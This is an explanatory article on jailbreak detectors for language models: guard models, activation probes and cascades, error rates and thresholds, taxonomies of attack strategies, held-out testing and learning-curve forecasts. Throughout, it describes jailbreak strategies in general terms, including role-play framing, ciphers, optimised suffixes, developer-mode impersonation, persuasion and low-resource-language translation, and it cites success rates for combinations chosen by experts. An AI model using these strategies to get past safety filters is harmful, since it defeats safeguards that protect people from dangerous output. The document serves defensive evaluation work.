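# How much attack data a jailbreak detector needs to catch new strategies

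## How jailbreak detectors are trained and scored

Developers of large language models train them to refuse certain requests, such as for instructions to make a biological weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer anyway. A jailbreak detector is a classifier that reads a prompt, an output or the model's internal activations and scores how likely a jailbreak is to be under way. Detectors learn from labelled examples, so a team with a few thousand labelled attacks has to decide whether to collect more and what kind, and estimate how many fewer attacks will get through as a result.

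A jailbreak attack combines a request with a strategy, which is a way of attacking that works for many requests. Suppose a developer trains a model never to explain how a certain card trick works. The model refuses a user who asks outright, but it explains the trick to a user who asks for a short story in which a retired magician teaches it to her granddaughter, move by move. Both users made the same request, and the story is the second user's strategy. A similar story could include a question about picking locks, and the question about the card trick could be written in a cipher instead. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) built a jailbreak data set by placing requests inside 261 wrappers, of which 257 were public templates such as role-play personas and four were encodings.

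### Kinds of detector

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe, such as Meta's Llama Guard. Fine-tuning can adjust every weight in the model, which allows it to learn fine distinctions, but the guard model has to process everything that the guarded model processes. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the normal running cost.

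Probes avoid the second reading by using activations, the numbers that the guarded model already computes for each token (a word or part of a word). A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1: $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the list of activations and $\sigma$ is the function that converts the sum. Training sets only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Wu and Wei tested two probes on a model with seven billion parameters. The simpler one has 3,584 weights, and the other, which uses activations from every layer of the model, has 100,352. The developer must also combine the token scores into one. A short harmful passage in a long prompt has little effect on a plain average, so Cunningham and colleagues kept a running average in which the newest token counts for half, and used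 its highest value.

Classifiers that use text embeddings don't need access to the model they protect. An off-the-shelf embedding model turns each prompt into a vector, placing similar texts close together, and a small conventional classifier learns which regions of the vector space contain attacks. *Rapid Response* (2024) describes one such classifier, a logistic regression fitted to 6,000 harmless queries and roughly 5,000 to 6,000 attacks, including machine-generated variations of observed attacks. *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (2024) used a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and listed retraining with little compute among its advantages. Some detectors also use labelled data to adjust the embeddings. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) trained embeddings to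 separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Classifying prompts by their distance to typical examples then came within 0.3 percentage points of a trained classifier's accuracy on two benchmarks.

In a cascade, a cheap detector screens all traffic and passes uncertain cases to a more expensive one. The average cost per prompt is the first detector's cost plus the second's cost multiplied by the share of prompts that reach it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set two cut-offs, so that the probe alone classified prompts with very low or very high scores and a language model classified the rest. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the cascade cost roughly one-fiftieth as much as Flash alone and had a lower error, although the error bars overlap.

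In Anthropic's 2025 work on low-compute monitors, Cunningham and colleagues compared several of these designs, all trained on the same set of about 70,000 synthetic prompts. Half the prompts sought information about bioweapons and half were harmless. Retraining just the last layer of the guarded model worked slightly better than a separate guard model that uses 25% as much compute as the guarded model. The running-average probe, which adds almost no compute, performed between guard models that use 2% and 9% as much. Using either the retrained layer or the probe as the first stage of a cascade cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss in detection. The 2,500 test attacks that came from human red-teamers (people who try to break a system in order to test it) had targeted other classifiers, so nobody had yet tried to defeat these detectors specifically.

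That test comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which started with a pair of guard models, one reading prompts and the other reading outputs. Attackers had got past the pair by scattering a request across pieces of computer code, or by having the model answer in code words that looked innocent without the prompt. An exchange classifier, which reads the output together with the prompt, caught some of these attacks but used more compute. Cascades then reduced the compute needed.

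| System | Computing cost relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two guard models | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of probe and guard model | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

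In the last system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the guard model, and the final score combines the outputs of both. The reduction in compute is large and hard to dispute. The gain in robustness is based on very few high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. At the first system's rate, 226,000 queries would have turned up about four, not far from the two found. The bounty terms and the questions also changed between rounds.

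### Miss rates, false positives and thresholds

A detector gives each input a score, and its operator picks a threshold above which the system flags the input. The miss rate is the share of attacks that score below the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that score above it. In the invented counts below, detectors A and B score the same 1,000 attacks and 10,000 harmless prompts.

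| Detector and threshold | Attacks flagged | Attacks missed | Miss rate | Harmless prompts flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, low threshold | 900 | 100 | 10% | 500 | 5% |
| A, high threshold | 600 | 400 | 40% | 100 | 1% |
| B, high threshold | 800 | 200 | 20% | 100 | 1% |

The first and last rows show A missing half as many attacks as B, but A misses twice as many when both have a false-positive rate of 1%. Miss rates mean little unless the false-positive rates match, because any detector can reach a miss rate of zero by flagging everything. Changing the threshold shifts the miss rates of real detectors just as much. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe that missed 35.0% of harmful passages at a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless sessions, and 6.9% at a threshold meant to flag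 5%. If a team's miss rate falls after it adds attack data, the team has to check that a lower threshold did not cause the drop.

Attack success rate is the share of attacks that obtain the forbidden output from the whole guarded system. If the guarded model refuses 150 of the 200 attacks that B misses, 50 of the 1,000 attacks succeed, a rate of 5%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a rate of about 1.4% for a probe reading all layers, measured on roughly 7,000 red-team exchanges. The probe's threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

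AUC needs no threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But it averages over every possible false-positive rate, including rates of 30% or 50%, which are too high for any service to accept. One of the detectors in *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026), called MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmful and harmless examples. When guarding Llama-3, it had an AUC of 0.918 on attacks that append an optimised string of characters to the request, but it caught only 0.2% of them at a threshold set for 5% false positives.

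Both numbers can be true because the attacks' scores cluster above those of most harmless prompts but just below the threshold. On Llama-2, the same detector caught 11.4% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. When the false-positive rate was limited to 1%, none of the four activation- or gradient-based detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested averaged above 41.6% of attacks caught across twelve attack families, on any of four models.

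### Why harmless data matters as much

Nearly all traffic is harmless, so even a detector with a low false-positive rate can raise far more false alarms than there are attacks. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack (an invented figure), a detector with a 1% false-positive rate raises about 100 false alarms for every attack.

The threshold is set using harmless prompts, and a poor choice of prompts gives a poor threshold. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on tidy, curated instructions, aiming for a 5% false positive rate, it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the guarded model. With the same attacks in the training data, MTK caught 96.5% of attacks on Llama-2 at that threshold and 57.0% after they reset the threshold on real traffic.

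Harmless examples also teach a detector to distinguish attacks from legitimate requests. If role-play appears only in the attacks, a detector can score well by flagging role-play. To prevent this, Wu and Wei paired each harmful request with a harmless one in the same wrapper, such as a question about printing passable banknotes with one about printing stage money. Kramár and colleagues trained on "hard negatives", harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks, such as how the Equifax breach of 2017 worked. When choosing a threshold, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss, and one on a hard negative less than half as heavily. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of the short hard negatives.

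### How well present detectors do on known attacks

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran ten published attacks against six filters in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They started from 417 harmful prompts and wrote or gathered a harmless counterpart on the same topic for each. The table gives each filter's error rates on the prompts without any attack applied, and the share of attacks on the model Mistral-7B that passed the filter. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request until it works, and CodeChameleon hides the request in a coding task that includes its own decryption function.

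| Filter | Plain harmful prompts missed | Harmless counterparts flagged | PAIR attacks passing | CodeChameleon attacks passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 4% | 6% | 9% | 20% |
| O3, a general reasoning model | 1% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI moderation API | 23% | 5% | 18% | 64% |
| GradSafe | 3% | 12% | 8% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 53% | 6% | 53% | 0% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

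Xin and colleagues concluded that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack. PromptGuard's results don't support this, because it also flagged every harmless prompt. O3's results do, although it flagged one in seven of the harmless counterparts. Those counterparts were unusually hard to tell apart from harmful requests (the history of bomb technology versus how to make a bomb), so ordinary traffic would probably trigger fewer false alarms. But most of the attacks were not designed to get past a filter, and the filters ran at different false-positive rates. GradSafe's miss rate also varied widely by strategy. It missed 3% of plain requests, 8% of attacks using one strategy and all attacks using another.

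False-positive rates also depend heavily on the harmless prompts a tester picks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports 0.6% for PromptGuard on its own harmless set, compared with the 100% above. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports 1.83% for Llama Guard on 1,805 prompts. Different versions and settings may account for part of the gap, but a false-positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test set.

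### Three ways to count attack data

The amount of attack data can mean the number of examples, the number of strategies they use, or the number of distinct harmful requests they contain. A set of 10,000 attacks might use 100 strategies with 100 requests each, or two strategies with 5,000 requests each, and either set would take about the same work to label.

Published test sets also mix up these counts. The 500 optimised-string attacks in the released MTK data all carried the same underlying request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 new ones, each with a different request. MTK caught 11.2% of them on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. When they deleted the string and kept everything else, MTK caught 93.5% and 96.9%, so the requests were not what caused the misses.

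The evidence is mixed on whether more training examples help. Alfano and colleagues' probe kept improving, with no clear plateau, up to about a million labelled passages, whereas Cunningham and colleagues, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained theirs on about a quarter of the available exchanges and found that more did not help. A small experiment on prompt injection (instructions planted in text that a model reads) suggests how much covering more attack strategies could help. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), a classifier with no training examples of certain attack types was 66.7% accurate on a test of coverage. Adding 24 examples of those types raised its accuracy to 96.5%, and adding more made no clear difference.

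## What makes an attack strategy new

An attack can be new to a detector in its request, its wording or its whole approach, and a detector that handles one kind of novelty may fail on another. Suppose a detector has been trained on two strategies, the magician's story about the card trick and a question written in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A later attack could differ from these in six ways.

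| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Request | The magician's story, with a question about picking locks |
| Wording | A rewritten story, in which an old conjuror instructs an apprentice |
| Variant | The question in Morse code instead of the Caesar cipher |
| Strategy in a known family | The question with a full stop after every letter |
| Family | A plea that the user will lose a job without the answer |
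| Combination | The magician's story, with the question inside it in the Caesar cipher |

A variant is a modified form of a strategy, and a family is a group of strategies that work by the same mechanism. Ciphers and stray full stops both disguise the text, so they belong to the same family. Whether an attack is new depends as much on the detector's training data as on the attack itself. For example, Morse code isn't new if the detector was trained on it.

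New requests seem to affect detection less than other kinds of novelty. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) tested the FrameShield detector on jailbreaks whose harmful goals were missing from its calibration data, and in most cases the detector did nearly as well as on familiar goals. Giving each optimised-string attack its own request also made almost no difference to MTK's performance on Llama-2, although Tehabsim and colleagues reused the old strings without optimising them again.

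### How taxonomies draw the lines

Whether an attack belongs to a known family depends on who defines the families. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) sorted jailbreaks into seven families by mechanism. They refined the scheme using a red-teaming challenge in which 48 participants from a master's course each had two hours to attack a bilingual Italian and English model. They labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations by hand.

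| Family | How it works | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Gives the model a role or a story to continue | 696 |
| Goal conflict | Adds instructions that compete with refusing, such as a fixed opening phrase | 624 |
| Cognitive overload | Buries the request in a complicated task or splits it into steps | 289 |
| Persuasion | Argues, flatters, pleads or threatens | 250 |
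| Data poisoning | Feeds in false premises or examples of compliance, or escalates gradually | 198 |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the text | 139 |
| Privilege escalation | Claims administrator rights, or that the model is already jailbroken | 100 |

The counts add up to 2,296, more than the number of conversations, because most conversations combine several techniques. Holding out a whole family therefore removes a lot of data. To train a detector without any examples of impersonation, a tester has to remove 696 conversations, just over half the data. Removing only the conversations that mainly use impersonation would leave many other examples of it in the training set.

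*BELLS-O* (2026) uses a coarser taxonomy, with thirteen techniques in three categories. It puts role-play and appeals to authority under psychological manipulation, whereas Giarrusso and colleagues put role-play under impersonation and appeals to authority under persuasion. If a detector trained on role-play catches appeals to authority, it has generalised to a new family under Giarrusso and colleagues' taxonomy, but to a new strategy in a known family under the *BELLS-O* taxonomy.

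*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) builds a fine-grained taxonomy of attacks from 932 papers, with 507 lowest-level categories, 316 of them for jailbreaking. With so many categories, almost any attack can count as an unseen strategy, but the boundaries are harder to apply. Two annotators reached an agreement of 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sixty of the categories each contain ten or more distinct techniques.

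Names are an even worse guide to whether an attack is new. Iyer and colleagues found GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string to the request, under 29 names in 376 papers. A tester who separates attacks by name could easily put the same attack in both the training data and the test. About a fifth of newly reported attacks extended the taxonomy, so most attacks that papers present as new would be familiar at the taxonomy's level of detail.

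### Three borderline cases

In a Caesar cipher with a shift of three, "card" becomes "fdug". In Morse code it becomes "-.-. .- .-. -..". The results have no character in common, but both methods replace each letter by a fixed rule, so Morse code is a new variant of the same strategy. Giarrusso and colleagues' category of linguistic encoding could include both. Even so, a detector that has learned the letter patterns of shifted English probably won't catch Morse code, though it should if it has learned to flag any text that doesn't look like ordinary language.

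A translated role-play is harder to classify because the answer depends on the language. Translation changes every word of the magician's story but keeps its strategy, so a French version is close to new wording if the detector handles French well. A Zulu version combines two strategies, because safety filters are often weak in languages with little training data and attackers translate requests into them for that reason. Both Giarrusso and colleagues and *BELLS-O* list low-resource languages as a separate technique. Most of the challenge conversations were in Italian, but only 139 of the 1,364 have an encoding label.

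The third case is an attack that combines techniques the detector has only trained on separately, such as a question written in cipher inside a role-play. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) classes such combinations as "mixed attacks", while Giarrusso and colleagues give them several labels. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to classify attacks by mechanism, which makes results easier to compare between organisations but can hide the second technique in a combination.

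Combinations should count as a separate degree of novelty because there are so many of them. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 basic techniques in *AI Security Leaderboard*, including 23 that can carry a request alone and 17 that transform text or turn it into other media. These can be combined into more than 100 million distinct attacks, even with at most one transformation per attack. No training set can cover them all, so a detector has to recognise combinations from their parts. A detector that catches each part alone can still miss the combination, for example when a cipher encodes an entire role-play story and hides the signs of role-play.

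### Transfer between attacks of the same type

In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested directly how similar a detector's training attacks need to be to the attacks it must catch. Their detector uses the probabilities that the guarded model assigns to possible tokens at each of the first five positions of its answer. It passes the 50 highest probabilities at each position, 250 numbers in total, to a support vector machine, a small conventional classifier. Attacks shift these probabilities, so the detector can flag an attack before the user sees an answer.

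The detector needed few training examples to catch attacks that used methods it had trained on. On the model Vicuna, it caught 76.3% of attacks with one training example per method and 93.7% with up to 200, while false positives fell from 23.1% to 11.8%. On Llama 2, it caught 96.6% with one example per method.

Candogan and colleagues then trained it on some attack methods and tested it on others, again with Vicuna. GCG and Adaptive both append optimised strings. AutoDAN evolves a readable prompt with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most successful versions. PAP, like PAIR, uses a language model to write the attack, but PAP specialises in persuasion. The table shows the share of attacks caught.

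| Attack in the test | Trained on GCG | Trained on AutoDAN | Trained on PAIR | Trained on GCG and PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98.0% | 0.0% | 34.0% | 99.0% |
| Adaptive | 70.9% | 0.0% | 46.2% | 92.4% |
| AutoDAN | 0.0% | 98.5% | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| PAIR | 5.3% | 0.0% | 82.7% | 70.7% |
| PAP | 36.0% | 2.5% | 84.0% | 68.0% |

A detector trained on GCG caught most Adaptive attacks, and one trained on PAIR caught PAP as often as it caught PAIR. One trained on AutoDAN, the only method of its type, was useless against the other attacks. Candogan and colleagues concluded that the detector needs examples of a similar type of attack but not of the exact attack, and that retraining it to add a new type takes seconds.

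The pattern is clear, but attack type doesn't explain all of it. Adding PAIR to GCG raised the share of Adaptive attacks caught from 70.9% to 92.4%, although PAIR belongs to a different type. The PAP test had only 25 prompts, so 84% is 21 prompts. Candogan and colleagues also don't give false-positive rates for these separately trained detectors, so some of the differences could come from one detector flagging more prompts overall.

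Candogan and colleagues also sort attacks by how the attacker produces the text, while Giarrusso and colleagues sort them by how the text works on the model. In the examples Candogan and colleagues print, an AutoDAN prompt tells the model to imitate a version of itself in developer mode, a PAIR prompt tells it to play a seasoned thief, and a PAP prompt appeals to its curiosity. By mechanism, the first two are impersonation and the third is persuasion. Under that grouping, the detector failed on a family it had trained on (0% when trained on AutoDAN and tested on PAIR) and succeeded on one it hadn't (84% when trained on PAIR and tested on PAP). The same results would therefore support opposite conclusions about transfer between families, depending on the grouping.

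Researchers can also measure an attack's novelty from the guarded model's activations. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, treated each of eleven attack methods in turn as unknown. Their monitor compares the model's activations on recent attacks with its typical activations for each known method, and it raises an alarm if even the best-matching method fits poorly. With a limit on false alarms, a version that used the last dozen attacks recognised 45.8% of switches to an unknown method, and one that used the whole history recognised 64.8%. So a method with a new name can still produce activations much like those of a known method.

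The distance from the nearest known method predicted which methods the monitor would recognise as new, with a correlation of 0.98. This result is less impressive because the monitor bases its alarms on the same distance. Recognising an attack as new is also a different task from telling it apart from a harmless prompt. But a team could calculate these distances for its own data to check whether a supposedly unseen strategy closely resembles one in the training set.

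### What each test design can show

Every test of a detector uses data held out of training, and the choice of that data determines how new the test attacks are to the detector.

| Test design | Data held out | What a low miss rate supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Random examples | The detector catches more attacks like those it has seen | Whether it relies on familiar templates |
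| Template-disjoint split | All examples of certain templates | It copes with new wording | Whether it copes with other forms of the strategy |
| Unseen variant | One variant, such as one cipher | It generalises within a strategy | Whether it copes with other strategies |
| Leave-one-strategy-out | One strategy at a time | It copes with a new strategy that may have relatives in training | Whether it needs those relatives |
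| Leave-one-family-out | One family at a time | It generalises across mechanisms | Whether the result survives a different taxonomy |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | One data set at a time | It doesn't depend on the format of one source | Whether it copes with new strategies, since the data set may contain none |
| Split by date | Everything after a cut-off date | It coped with the changes that took place in that period | Which kind of novelty caused the misses, and what attackers will do next |

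A random split tests new requests only if the tester keeps all attacks that make the same request on one side of the split. None of the seven designs reliably tests new combinations. To test the combination of role-play and ciphers, for example, the tester has to train the detector on attacks that use only one of them and hold out every attack that uses both.

Many data sets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts. Of the 17 used in *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), six were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. A classifier given features of a model's activations could tell which data set a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, so a detector tested on a random split can do well by recognising the source. Testing on a data set left out of training removes that shortcut, but its prompts may differ from the training prompts in topic, style and strategy all at once.

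Related data in training can also inflate a result. When Fomin held out two collections of plain harmful requests one at a time, a probe classified 71.1% of them correctly, but when he held out both together, accuracy fell to 44.6%. For two jailbreak collections, the same change only lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 69.8%.

A team also has to set the detector's threshold using known strategies, as Qian and colleagues did in their experiments. If the team lowers the threshold after seeing which held-out attacks got through, it has in effect trained on them.

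### What ten held-out strategies can prove

Suppose a team holds out ten strategies in turn and its detector catches all ten, meaning that it flags at least 90% of the examples of each (an invented standard). Let $q$ be the share of all strategies that the detector would fail to catch. If the ten are a random draw from all strategies, the probability of catching every one is $(1-q)^{10}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

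$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

A detector that catches all ten strategies in a test could still miss about a quarter of strategies in general. If it had missed one of the ten, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 39%. Lowering the bound to 5% requires 59 strategies without a miss, and lowering it to 1% requires 299.

Testing a thousand prompts per strategy would give the team a precise miss rate for those ten strategies but no information about any others. If the detector caught all 10,000 prompts and the team treated them as independent draws, the team would calculate an upper bound of 0.03% on the miss rate. But prompts that share a strategy tend to be caught or missed together. Candogan and colleagues' detector, for example, caught 98% of one attack and none of another.

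Published tests often include fewer than ten attack families. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. When each of four attack families was held out of training in turn, the detector caught 99.98% of attacks on average, with no false positives. Each test used about 2,000 inputs, but with only four families, the 95% upper bound on the share of new families the detector would fail on is 53%.

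A finer taxonomy makes the bound look better without any new data. If a detector caught everything in the *BELLS-O* taxonomy, its bound would be 63% when the team counted three categories and 21% when the team counted thirteen techniques. The lower figure is justified only if the techniques are independent draws, and the transfer from GCG to Adaptive suggests that related techniques are often not independent.

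The calculation also wrongly assumes that attackers pick strategies at random from the same pool as testers. Testers mostly use published attacks, which the detector's designers may have had in mind, while attackers look for whatever gets past the detector. Timm and colleagues measured the effect of selection by attacking complete AI systems with 1,000 random combinations of their techniques and 500 chosen by experts. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five risk areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

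| System | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |

The experts hadn't even tailored their combinations to a particular system. Attackers who can adapt also tend to choose strategies that tests neglect. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) compared public collections of prompt injections and found that contestants in an email-injection competition favoured mechanisms that curated benchmarks under-represent. The 26% bound therefore doesn't limit how often a determined attacker will succeed, because they can keep trying strategies until one works and then use it for every request.

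## How a learning curve is fitted and extrapolated

A test measures a detector's miss rate at one amount of training data. To predict how more data would change that rate, a team can train the same detector on several smaller amounts, plot the test error against the amount, and fit a formula to the points. This plot is called a learning curve. Extending the formula past the last point forecasts the error with more data than the team has collected.

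### The formula

The usual formula is a power law with a floor:

$$E(n) = c + a\,n^{-b}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training attacks and $E(n)$ is the test error, such as the miss rate at a false-positive rate of 1%. The floor $c$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The scale $a$ sets how far the curve starts above the floor, and the exponent $b$ sets how fast that gap shrinks. Multiplying the data by $k$ divides the gap by $k^b$. If $b$ is 0.5, four times as much data halves the gap. If $b$ is 0.1, halving the gap takes about 1,000 times as much data.

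A power law with no floor is a straight line with slope $-b$ on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. Adding a floor makes the line bend and level off.

The floor depends on the detector, the test set and the mix of attacks. Mislabelled test examples raise it, and so does a model too small to learn more from extra data. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained speech recognisers of several sizes. One with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours. If the fitted floor is above a team's target, more data of the same kind won't help, but a different detector might.

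### Where the formula came from

Researchers have fitted power laws to learning curves for decades. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, describe a 1994 method that extrapolated learning curves to decide whether a neural network was worth training in full. Theory mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but Hestness and colleagues measured exponents between 0.07 and 0.35 when they trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on subsets of the training data that roughly doubled in size. Halving the error takes about seven times as much data at an exponent of 0.35 and about 20,000 times as much at 0.07. Better model designs lowered the whole curve but barely changed its exponent.

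They also found that the power law fails for very small training sets. With fewer than about 25 images per class, their image classifiers did little better than guessing, so a fit that includes such points can be badly wrong.

In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), Rosenfeld and colleagues added model size to the formula and checked its predictions against results left out of the fit. They fitted it to models with at most a sixteenth of the full-size model's parameters, trained on at most an eighth of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. For larger models and data sets, the predictions had a mean relative error of 4.5%.

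Two recent studies used classifiers that resemble some jailbreak detectors. In *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (Ding, 2026), 127 graduate students fitted the formula to conventional classifiers and regression models, including logistic regression and random forests. The curve explained more than 80% of the variation in error in 77.7% of 1,648 fits. The median exponent was 0.33 for random forests and 0.83 for linear and logistic regression, well above most of those that Hestness and colleagues found, but the floors were often high. In *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025) used a classifier much like a linear probe, training a single linear layer on the output of a frozen image model to recognise diseases in chest X-rays.

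### A worked example with three points

Suppose a detector misses 20% of test attacks after training on 1,000 attacks, 12% after 4,000 and 8% after 16,000 (all invented numbers). The data grows fourfold at each step, so the gap above the floor has to shrink by the same factor both times:

$$\frac{20-c}{12-c} = \frac{12-c}{8-c}$$

The solution is $c = 4$. The gaps are then 16, 8 and 4 percentage points. Each fourfold increase in data halves the gap, so the exponent is 0.5 and the curve is

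$$E(n) = 4\% + 16\% \cdot \left(\frac{n}{1000}\right)^{-0.5}$$

For a miss rate of 5%, the gap has to fall to 1 point, a sixteenth of its size at 1,000 attacks. That takes $16^2 = 256$ times as much data, or 256,000 attacks. A miss rate of 3% is below the floor, so the detector will not reach it with any amount of data.

A team that assumed the miss rate had no floor would instead fit a straight line on logarithmic axes. The best-fitting line has an exponent of 0.33 and gives miss rates of 19.7%, 12.4% and 7.9%, all within half a percentage point of the measurements. But it reaches a 5% miss rate at about 63,000 attacks, a quarter of the first estimate, and 3% at about 295,000.

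The measurements are too imprecise to show which curve is right. With 1,000 independent test attacks, a miss rate of 12% has a standard error of about one percentage point, more than twice the line's largest deviation from the data. A fourth measurement at 64,000 training attacks would be more useful, since the curves predict miss rates of 6.0% and 5.0% there, but telling those apart reliably would still take several thousand test attacks.

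The estimate is just as sensitive to the last measurement. The table shows how the fit with a floor changes if the miss rate at 16,000 attacks is half a point lower or higher, a difference smaller than that measurement's standard error.

| Miss rate at 16,000 attacks | Fitted floor | Attacks needed for a 5% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 1.7% | 63,000 |
| 8.0% | 4.0% | 256,000 |
| 8.5% | 5.8% | Unreachable |

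Three points are also too few to test the formula. It has three adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through these points whether or not the true curve is a power law.

### How to fit a real curve

A more reliable fit needs more sizes and repeated training runs. The procedure has eight steps.

1. Set aside one test set and use it at every size. Attacks from known strategies give one curve, and attacks from held-out strategies give another.

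2. Draw training subsets whose sizes grow by a constant factor, such as 500, 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 16,000. Each subset should contain the one before it, which reduces the noise between sizes. Random subsets keep the mix of strategies roughly constant, so a curve with the number of strategies as a second variable needs a different design. The amount of harmless data matters too. Nechaev and colleagues kept five normal X-rays for every diseased one, whereas a team that holds its harmless data fixed will get a different curve.

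3. Repeat the whole series with several random seeds, drawing new subsets each time. Nechaev and colleagues trained ten classifiers at each size.

4. Tune the detector's settings again at each size, using data outside the test set. Settings that suit 500 attacks may hold the detector back at 16,000. Ding kept the settings fixed, and one method, Lasso, learned nothing from small samples because its penalty on large weights pushed them all to zero. Only 23.8% of its curves fitted well.

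5. Reset the threshold at each size so that the false-positive rate stays the same.

6. Fit the curve by weighted least squares, which means choosing $a$, $b$ and $c$ to minimise
$$\sum_i \frac{\left(E_i - c - a\,n_i^{-b}\right)^2}{s_i^2}$$
where $E_i$ is the average error at size $n_i$ and $s_i$ is its standard error. Noisy measurements then count for less. None of the three parameters should be negative. Taking logarithms first is simpler but changes the weights, because a one-point deviation at 5% then counts about as much as a four-point deviation at 20%.

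7. Calculate bootstrap intervals. Draw a random sample of the test attacks with replacement, do the same with the seeds, refit the curve, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the forecasts form the interval. It is better to resample whole strategies than single prompts, because prompts that share a strategy aren't independent. Some refits will have a floor above the target, and the team should report how many.

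8. Withhold the largest sizes, fit the curve to the rest, and compare its predictions with the withheld results. A curve fitted up to 4,000 attacks that can't predict the miss rate at 16,000 is a poor guide to 64,000. If the predictions hold up, refit using all the points.

Even a careful bootstrap leaves out some uncertainty. Ding's students followed one protocol with the same random seed, but their exponents for the same data and method still varied by about 14% on average, because the protocol didn't specify details such as how to handle missing values. In the invented example, raising or lowering the exponent by up to 14% while keeping the floor and the last point fixed changes the estimate from 256,000 attacks to between 180,000 and 400,000.

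### Curves with other shapes

Viering and Loog list 14 formulas that researchers have fitted to learning curves. The main alternative to the power law is the exponential, $E(n) = c + a\,e^{-kn}$. Each additional thousand attacks shrinks the gap between the error and its floor $c$ by a constant fraction in an exponential, whereas a power law requires a doubling of the data for each such reduction, so progress slows down much more. A broken power law has one exponent up to a certain dataset size and another beyond it.

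The table fits four formulas to the same three invented miss rates.

| Formula | Fit to the three points | Attacks needed for 5% | Attacks needed for 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with floor | Exact | 256,000 | Unreachable |
| Power law without floor | Within half a point | 63,000 | 295,000 |
| Broken power law, changing at 4,000 | Exact | 80,000 | 458,000 |
| Exponential with floor | Exact | Unreachable | Unreachable |

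The exponential has a floor of 7.9%, so it predicts that more data would barely help. All four curves fall and then flatten between 1,000 and 16,000 attacks, and each has enough adjustable parameters to match the flattening there. They differ in how much further they fall after the last measurement, where there is no data to compare them with.

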